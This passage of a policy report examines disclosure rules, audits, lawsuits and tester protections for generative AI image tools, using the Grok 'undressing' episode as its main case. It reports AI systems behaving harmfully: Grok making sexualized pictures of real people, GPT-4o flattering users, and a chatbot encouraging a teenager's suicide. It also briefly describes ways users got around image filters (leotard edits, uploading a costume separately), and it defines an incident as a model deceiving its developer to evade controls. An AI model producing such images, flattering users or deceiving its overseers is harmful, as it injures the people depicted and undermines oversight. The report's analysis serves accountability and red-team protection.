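| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 also puts some lighter duties on developers that meet the computing threshold but not the revenue one. Every developer that meets the computing threshold must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, meaning one above that threshold. The report must cover such things as the model's intended uses and kinds of output. Large developers, which meet both thresholds, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They must separately publish a general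 plan for managing those risks and update it at least once a year.

California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. It must also involve something on a short list, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

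A harmful image feature can fall outside these laws for two reasons. First, training a separate image generator may take much less computing power than the threshold. Second, even if the model is large enough, the laws don't cover this kind of harm. Grok made millions of sexualized pictures in under two weeks, but they didn't cause 50 deaths or destroy property, and undressing someone in a picture isn't on the list. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without telling the state about such an episode or about a chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide.

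Legislators chose this scope because they were worried about rarer and larger disasters. A company's compliance with these laws is therefore not evidence about its photo editor.

### Audits that the company pays for

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The White House said on December 3 that six of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Grok's owner SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. Hiring an auditor also doesn't commit a company to publishing the findings.

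The EU has more experience with paid audits, and it isn't very encouraging. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, write that auditors of systemic risks have mostly checked only procedures. For the photo editor, such an auditor would confirm that the company had a risk assessment, a complaints form and a named person in charge. An auditor who tested the editor itself would send it a few thousand hostile requests and compare the results with the company's claims.

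Bekavac and Palmieri also report that X received the only critical audit report of the first cycle and then changed auditors. The change doesn't prove that X was punishing criticism, since a company may change auditors for ordinary reasons such as price, but other audit firms will have noticed it. A regulator could remove much of the temptation for auditors to soften their criticism by choosing the auditor itself and making the company pay.

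### Why Grok was missing from X's risk reports

Vergnolle compared X's risk reports with what happened on the platform. X did not assess Grok as a risk in any of the three annual reports. In one, it acknowledged that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) was a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that its controls were managing the risk, and classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She also found that X treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting what minors could access. That approach overlooks children who have never used X but appear in someone else's photo.

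The omission is easier to excuse in some of the reports than in others. X's first assessment was due in August 2023, a little over two months before Grok launched. X added the tool for editing other people's photos only in December 2025, so an annual report written before then couldn't have covered it, though the separate assessment before the tool's launch should have. If X kept to the yearly schedule, the third report would have been due about three months after 404 Media reported that people were asking Grok to undress women, which makes the omission there the hardest to excuse.

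The low rating for CSAM could also have been defensible when X wrote it, if it referred to uploads of known images, which fingerprint matching detects well. But an assessment that leaves out the image generator can't account for newly generated images.

Article 34 requires platforms to assess risks from their service and its "related systems". Vergnolle distinguished three variants of Grok and examined its legal and technical connections with X. She concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it in its reports.

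Some arguments support a narrower reading. The EU applies these duties to a particular service, in this case the social network. A different company made Grok, and people can use its separate website and app without an X account. If every product that shares an owner or a login with a platform counted as related, an annual assessment could cover much of a conglomerate's business, and the most important risks might get less attention.

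That argument works fairly well for the standalone app but badly for Grok's public account, which posted its pictures on X. X could have left the app out of its report and still assessed the public account.

The European Commission could settle much of this in its pending case on Grok. Pingen notes that the case covers X's audit duties as well as its risk assessments. Vergnolle wants the Commission to set clear limits on what counts as a related system, so that platforms can't leave out integrated services at will. A simple test would be whether the tool can publish to the platform or use material from it. The photo editor can do both, so its company would have to include it even if a subsidiary ran the model.

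### The €120 million fine

X has already paid a price for poor transparency, or at least been told to. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined it €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. The decision had nothing to do with Grok's pictures. According to Pingen, it concerned three breaches:

- X sold its blue checkmark, which looked like proof of identity, without meaningfully checking who the buyer was.
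- Its public archive of advertisements lacked key information, such as who had paid for them, and was hard to use.
- It didn't give researchers effective access to public data.

The third breach accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to Bekavac and Palmieri. X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications poorly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and banned them from collecting it independently. X also refused Fontana and colleagues this kind of access.

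On the same day, the Commission closed a similar case against TikTok without a fine. TikTok promised to show each advertisement in its archive exactly as users had seen it and to update the archive within 24 hours. As in the TikTok Lite case, the company conceded early and got a faster and cheaper result.

Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that Musk, X and xAI Holdings each appealed the fine to the EU's General Court on February 16, 2026. X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and accused officials of "prosecutorial bias", according to Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026). The company also argues that the Commission violated its right to due process.

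The US government has asked to join the case on X's side. Its arguments, in the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), are mostly about who can be held responsible. The Commission held Musk and his companies jointly liable and referred to the turnover of the whole "economic unit" he controls. The department objects that this reaches a private individual and unrelated American companies, and that it ignores the corporate veil, the principle that a company's debts generally aren't its shareholders' debts.

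That principle is important, and a shareholder of an ordinary company would be alarmed to receive such a bill. But if regulators could look only at the subsidiary that runs a platform, an owner could shrink any fine by moving revenue elsewhere. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said the Commission had "a lot of evidence" and would defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

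The judges must first decide whether to let the United States take part, according to Crofts (2026) in *US government seeks to back X in Digital Services Act appeal*. They don't appear to have decided by early December. A group of researchers has asked to join on the other side, according to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *CITR Members Intervene in DSA Court Case to uphold Data Access*. The group argues that X's conduct kept its members from using public data.

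The ruling could affect generative features even though the fine doesn't concern one. If the court takes a narrow view of who provides a service, companies may find it easier to argue that they aren't responsible for a generator run by a sister company. The court could also decide the case on narrower grounds and leave that question open.

### What X has promised researchers

An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so X has to fix the breaches while it contests the fine. On July 16, 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop banning them from scraping (automatically collecting data from its pages).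 X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them.

The European Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient overall, partly because of how X proposed to audit it. The Commission clarified several points and went ahead. X's deadline is in mid-January 2027, so it is too early to say whether researchers are getting better access.

Access alone may not give researchers what they need. Bekavac and Palmieri tested the research tools of Instagram and TikTok, which they consider the most mature. During the 2024 US election and the 2025 German election, they ran accounts on both platforms and recorded every post the accounts were shown. They then requested the same posts through each platform's research tool.

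Instagram's tool covered only accounts above a certain number of followers, which excluded 49.35% of the posts that the researchers' accounts had seen. On TikTok, 17.7% to 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political posts, and some of the inaccessible posts had reached millions of people.

The posts that remained had lost much of their information. TikTok's website sent 186 pieces of data with each post, but its research tool provided only 32. For Instagram, the numbers were 236 and 100. The missing fields included AI labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach. Researchers relying on these tools would struggle to repeat the labeling audits or count how many AI-made pictures a platform had recommended.

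Meta's tool also allowed only 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a few viral posts could use them all. X's plan does not rule out similar limits, since X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining "appropriate".

The promise on scraping may be the most useful one, because Bekavac and Palmieri found the gaps by collecting data independently. But X has agreed only to stop forbidding scraping in its contract with users, and it could still block researchers by technical means.

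Platforms have a good reason for some limits on researchers' access to data, since people who post to a few friends may not expect a university to store their pictures. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X was selling comparable access to anyone for $5,000 a month. This is a strong answer to a general claim of confidentiality, but a weaker one for deleted posts, because a researcher may want to study a fake nude that the woman depicted has fought to remove.

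### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project run mainly from Stanford, scores AI developers across the industry on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition. The questions cover the resources that went into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself and its release, and its use and effects. Each question has written criteria for a sufficient answer.

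The researchers ask companies to submit a report on their main model. If a company doesn't, the researchers gather its public information themselves, with help from an AI agent whose findings they check by hand. Companies can clarify their practices before the scores become final.

The 13 companies averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

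The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 17 points below the 2024 average of 58, but much of the drop came from changes to the index. The researchers changed the questions and made several of them harder. They also scored four companies for the first time, all with low results, and without those four the 2025 average would have been about 49. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

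These scores provide little information about a photo editor. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the model the index rated for xAI and o3 as the one for OpenAI. Midjourney's V7 was the only dedicated image generator among the 13 models. A point for disclosing energy use also counts as much as a point for explaining how the company tests for harm, and a company with a dangerous product could get full marks if it documented the product thoroughly.

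The index is more useful for showing which subjects companies avoid. Wan and colleagues found that companies are most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and how that use affects them. Companies publish plenty of test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

### System cards for image generators

The cards for image generators show the same pattern, although companies disclose different things. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) begins by identifying the system as a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, and names the company's legal representative in the EU. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 doesn't describe the generator's design and lists the sources of its training data only in broad terms, such as public information and material from partners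 and users. Google DeepMind's card for Nano Banana 2 warns about everyday faults that OpenAI's card doesn't cover, including mixing up left and right.

OpenAI explains its safeguards in much more detail and publishes failure rates for each category of hostile prompt. It warns that the automated grader may make mistakes and that the categories differ in size, but it doesn't give the sizes, so readers can't judge how reliable each percentage is.

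OpenAI's table has no column for the number of prompts tested, but readers can sometimes work it out from the failure rates. In the extremism category, the older Images 2.0 model failed on 2.56% of prompts, which matches one failure in 39. The other percentages in that category also fit 39 prompts. If that is the right number, the newer models' failure rate of 0.00% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The test could also have used a multiple of 39 prompts, such as 78, which would lower that limit to about 4%. By the same method, the 0.52% failure rate for sexual prompts looks like one failure in 193.

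Other statements have no numbers. OpenAI writes that its monitor for biological risks performs about as well as the similar monitors for text, but it doesn't say how well those perform. It runs extra evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors but doesn't report the results. It suspends accounts "in some cases" of repeated misuse without saying how many.

The card's largest omission is data on what happens after launch. OpenAI says it studied how harms occur in real use and has expanded its monitoring, but all the failure rates in the card come from prompts that OpenAI's staff designed. Readers can't tell whether people make hundreds or millions of forbidden pictures each week. A precise estimate would be hard but not impossible. Williams and colleagues published failure rates per 100,000 real replies for ChatGPT's text models, and a company could do the same for pictures by checking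 a random sample.

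## How much transparency can reasonably be expected?

Companies could publish how often their generative features fail in real use without revealing much sensitive information, although few do. They have better reasons to keep other details private, such as a filter's exact settings. In the United States, the Constitution also limits what governments can make them say about contested subjects.

### Objections and replies

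xAI made the trade-secret argument forcefully when it sued over California's law on training data. Its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A company may spend a year finding out which pictures improve a photo editor, and a rival who reads the list can skip that work. But the number of fake nudes an editor produced doesn't tell a rival how to build one.

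Companies also fear that what they disclose will be used against them in court. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote OpenAI's admission that launching the flattering GPT-4o update was "the wrong call," but would have no such statement from a company that explained nothing. US federal courts already refuse to treat later repairs as proof of fault. Lawmakers could protect published postmortems in a similar way and still let victims obtain the internal records behind them.

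Cost is a bigger problem for small companies. If two people need a month to produce a report, that is about 3% of a year's work for a company with five employees and 0.0003% for one with 50,000. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that California's training-data law has no size threshold. But a tiny nudify site can harm thousands of people, so the number of pictures a tool makes would be a better threshold than staff or revenue.

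Researchers reply that claims nobody can check are worth little. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, notes that developers cite their own red-teaming as evidence of safety but don't release tests that outsiders can repeat. Victims have a more immediate need. A woman whose photo someone has altered needs to know whether the same request would still work, and she can't learn that from a general statement about strong safeguards.

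Regulators want figures they can compare. Even OpenAI's system cards divide failures by different totals, so a regulator comparing ten companies would need a few figures that all ten define the same way. Companies can fairly object that one format won't suit both a photo editor and a chatbot, which is a reason to give each kind of tool its own format.

### Would disclosure help abusers?

Some disclosures would help people get around safeguards, but the risk depends on the information.

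| Information | What an abuser could do with it | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | Little, beyond choosing the weakest tool | Everyone |
| Written rules | Ask for pictures just inside the limits | Everyone |
| Failure rate in each language | Switch to the weakest language | Everyone, once the company has fixed serious gaps |
| Hostile requests that worked | Copy them | Auditors |
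| Number of violations before a suspension | Stop one short | Auditors |
| Blocked words and filter thresholds | Reword requests until they should pass | Auditors |
| A copy of the classifier | Practice without limit | Auditors, on the company's computers |

Publishing the overall failure rate carries some risk, because abusers could compare figures to decide which generator to try first. But app stores, advertisers and schools could use the same figures to avoid weak generators, which abusers can already find by trying them.

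A copy of the classifier is much more dangerous. Account limits restrict how often people can try requests on the live tool, but someone with a copy could test thousands of versions of a request offline and send only those that pass.

Keeping a weak filter's settings secret doesn't protect it for long, though. After X blocked bikini edits, people didn't need to know its settings to discover that Grok would still edit images to put women in leotards.

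### What the US Constitution allows

A law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech, so courts may have to decide whether it violates the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts use. Judges have applied a different one in each of three recent cases brought by Elon Musk's companies.

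| Standard | What the government must show | Case | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | *X Corp. v. Bonta*, on moderation reports in California | X won |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary | *xAI v. Bonta*, on training data in California | xAI lost the first round and appealed |
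| Relaxed review | The law requires uncontroversial facts, is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome | *X Corp. v. James*, on moderation reports in New York | X lost |

The two easier standards apply only to commercial speech, which includes advertising and, according to some courts, other information about the terms on which a company offers a product.

The first case concerned AB 587, a California law for social media companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue. Twice a year, they had to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, how many posts they had flagged in each category, and what they did about those posts. Fines could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

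A federal appeals court blocked those parts in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in September 2024. Judge Smith reasoned that the reports weren't advertisements, that companies had no economic motive to write them, and that they would reveal a company's opinions on fraught questions, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. When California argued that it wanted only transparency, Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He found the law broader than necessary. For example, the state could have asked whether a company moderates a subject without making it define that subject, though the court didn't say that such a law would be constitutional.

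Free-speech advocates have a strong argument that disclosure rules can pressure companies to remove lawful speech. Most hate speech and misinformation is legal in the United States, so a company that must send an attorney general figures on the lawful posts it left up will have a good idea of what he wants removed. AEI, a conservative think tank, quotes the technology writer Mike Masnick's view that California was using transparency "as a weapon to pressure companies".

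In February 2025, California conceded in a settlement that the blocked parts of its transparency law were unconstitutional. It also paid X $345,576 toward the company's costs, according to Goldman (2025), in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*. Companies must still file their terms of service and explain, for example, when software enforces those terms and when people review its decisions. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the duty to describe moderation practices is also unconstitutional, and he expects compliance staff to water down their descriptions.

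New York has a very similar law, but federal judge John Cronan dismissed X's challenge to it on August 26, 2026. He ruled that the law only makes companies "speak truthfully about their offerings", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026). He compared the required reports to calorie counts at Burger King, which are facts even though the menu reflects the company's choices, according to The Jerusalem Post. AEI had used calories to make the opposite point about California's law. The New York ruling would have been different if the law had required companies to explain the reasons for their policies, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies*.

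The two rulings are hard to reconcile. The appeals court that covers California doesn't bind judges in New York, so companies may have to file reports in one state that the other can't require.

The third case is directly about AI. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. xAI argues that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

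On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that the summaries help people compare AI products, which probably makes them commercial speech. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI's trade-secret claim was too general because the company hadn't said its own datasets were unusual. But Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim.

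An appeals court heard arguments on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the decision may not settle whether the law is constitutional.

One free-speech group, the Knight First Amendment Institute, sided against xAI by filing a brief in support of California's law. In the brief, described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that accurate information about products helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens. But the summaries may not help much. OpenAI's summary names only broad types of sources, so rivals learn little from it, but an illustrator can't use it to find out whether OpenAI used her drawings.

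Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts about a product rather than judgments. For the photo editor, a state would have a stronger case for asking how many of 3,000 test edits exposed more of someone's body than for asking how the company defines misogyny. Requests for statistics can also fail, as California's request for post counts did, along with the definitions those counts depended on.

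European-style risk assessments could be vulnerable too. The same appeals court blocked a California law that made companies report on risks to children, because it required them to give opinions on what was harmful. Sokhansanj and Arnold also suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful, and a count of fake nudes would do that. Companies can still publish such figures voluntarily.

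### What confidential audits can and can't do

Companies can show auditors the sensitive details without giving them to rivals or abusers. An auditor can also check a published failure rate without revealing any of the test requests. Suppose the photo editor's company reports a failure rate of 0.1% on hostile requests, and an auditor sends 3,000 new ones of similar difficulty. About three should succeed. If the reported rate were correct, 12 or more would succeed in only about one in 14,000 such audits, so a result of 12 would mean the company's figure is probably wrong for those requests.

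When an audit is confidential, the public still has to trust the auditor. Researchers can't repeat the tests, and an auditor who has promised secrecy can't warn users about a flaw the company hasn't fixed. A regulator that receives the full report may also lack the staff to act on it.

A better contract would let the auditor publish the method, the number of tests, the result and a short description of any serious problem that remains. The company could remove details that would help someone repeat an attack, but not the fact that the attack worked.

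### A thin postmortem and a useful one

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o rollback within a few days. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the first "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, which reminded him of a good postmortem for a service outage.

| Question | First account | Second account, May 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the flattery? | Too much weight on short-term feedback | A new feedback signal and other changes that together weakened the main one |
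| Why did the tests miss it? | No explanation | None of the launch tests measured it |
| Did anyone notice beforehand? | No mention | Some testers did, and managers launched anyway |
| When did staff act? | No timeline | A day-by-day timeline |
| How many conversations went wrong? | No figure | No figure |

OpenAI's promise was also more specific in the second account. In the first, it said it was building more guardrails to increase honesty, which could describe almost any later change. In the second, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and an outsider could later ask to see those tests.

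OpenAI also separated what it knew from what it suspected. It had seen ChatGPT's memory make the flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. An engineer at another company could use that information to decide what to test.

### A disclosure list for the photo editor

The following list is a proposal for a large social network. A small company could publish less often, but it should still disclose serious incidents.

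| When | What to publish | Reason | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | The rules, with examples of allowed and refused edits | People can tell whether an edit breaks them | Some users will aim just inside the limits |
| Launch | Hostile requests tested and failures, by type of harm | Readers can judge how much the test proves | A harder test makes the company look worse |
| Launch | Share of lawful test requests refused | Readers can see what the safeguards cost users | The result depends on which requests staff choose |
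| Launch | A broad summary of the training data | People can learn whether the company used public posts | Rivals may copy its choices |
| Every three months | Forbidden pictures per million edits | The figure reflects real use | A small sample gives an uncertain answer |
| Every three months | Estimated number of lawful edits blocked | Lawful users can see whether the filter is too strict | People disagree about borderline edits |
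| Every three months | Complaints from people pictured, and removal times | Victims can see whether the one-hour promise holds | False complaints may inflate the total |

The company can answer most of these objections by publishing more detail. It should describe how hard the tests were and report both the total number of complaints and the number it upheld. The training-data summary can name types of sources without naming every supplier.

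A company should publish the number of forbidden pictures as a range. Suppose staff check 30,000 randomly chosen edits and find three forbidden pictures. That is 100 per million, or 500 a day if people make 5 million edits a day. With only three cases, the true figure could be from about 100 to 1,500 a day. Even a range this wide would show that a claim of ten a day was almost certainly wrong.

After an incident, the company should publish what it knows in stages, each with a deadline. The deadlines should apply whenever staff can reproduce a sexual edit of a real person made without that person's consent, and whenever a fault leads the company to restrict or withdraw a function. Otherwise, it could withdraw a function without explaining why.

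| Deadline after confirmation | What to disclose | Reason | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The fault, what staff have switched off and how to get a picture removed | People can act quickly | Early information may be wrong |
| 3 days | A private notice to each person pictured whom the company can identify | They may not know that the picture exists | The notice may cause distress |
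| 14 days | The cause, a timeline, an estimate of the harm and any earlier warnings | Outsiders can judge the company's decisions | Lawyers may use it in court |
| 90 days | New test results and the status of each promised change | Readers can see whether the fix worked | It brings back bad publicity |

The company can state in its first notice that the facts may change. It should leave the picture out of the private notice and let the person choose whether to see it. Fourteen days is a reasonable deadline for the main account, since OpenAI published its second account four days after starting the rollback. Legal risk is the strongest objection to publishing the main account, but the company could describe its decisions without naming individual employees.

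Some records should go only to auditors and to regulators with the power to request them.

| Record | Reason | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests, including those that worked | Auditors can tell whether the test was too easy | A leak would help abusers |
| Filter settings and suspension rules | Auditors can check that the live tool matches the one staff tested | Rivals could learn from a leak |
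| Launch approvals and staff warnings | Auditors can learn whether managers knew of the problem | Staff may put less in writing |
| A log of all incidents, including minor ones | Auditors can find faults that never reached the press | It may contain private information |

The auditor can inspect the first two on the company's own computers and read the log with names removed. The objection about staff warnings is harder to answer. Requiring managers to respond in writing to every serious warning would help, because failing to respond would then itself be a violation.

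### Protection for outside testers

Even a good auditor will miss flaws that users and researchers find. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. Company policies often discouraged outside evaluation. A researcher who tries to make a tool produce forbidden pictures may lose the account needed for the test, and may also be sued.

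X has sued two nonprofits that scraped posts to study hate speech. Appeals judges seemed skeptical of X's attempt to revive the claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. But a small research group has to pay lawyers even if it wins.

Klyman and colleagues want a safe harbor for good-faith research. In a separate 2025 proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and others also called for a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. A shared system is useful because the same trick may work on several generators. Someone who discovers that uploading a costume separately gets around one filter shouldn't have to find the right contact at each company.

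Companies have adopted parts of this. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbor for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). It defines good-faith research and authorizes responsible tests, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. But a company's promise can't protect testers from criminal law, such as the US ban on making child sexual abuse material.

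CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI chooses the members of its red-team network and commissions their work, which takes some of them only five to ten hours a year. It has a separate program for researchers who study safety and misuse. Testers get permission and sometimes payment, but the company decides who takes part, so these arrangements can't replace protection for people it didn't choose.

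A harasser could claim to be a researcher under a wider safe harbor. To reduce that risk, the photo editor's company could protect only testers who use pictures of themselves or of consenting adults, keep the results private, stop once they have confirmed a flaw and report it promptly. The company would promise not to sue these testers or suspend their accounts.

The company should also let testers publish after 90 days, even if it hasn't fixed the flaw. Without a deadline, it could keep a finding secret indefinitely by never fixing the flaw. If the flaw still isn't fixed, the tester can publish the type of picture and the success rate but leave out the wording that worked.
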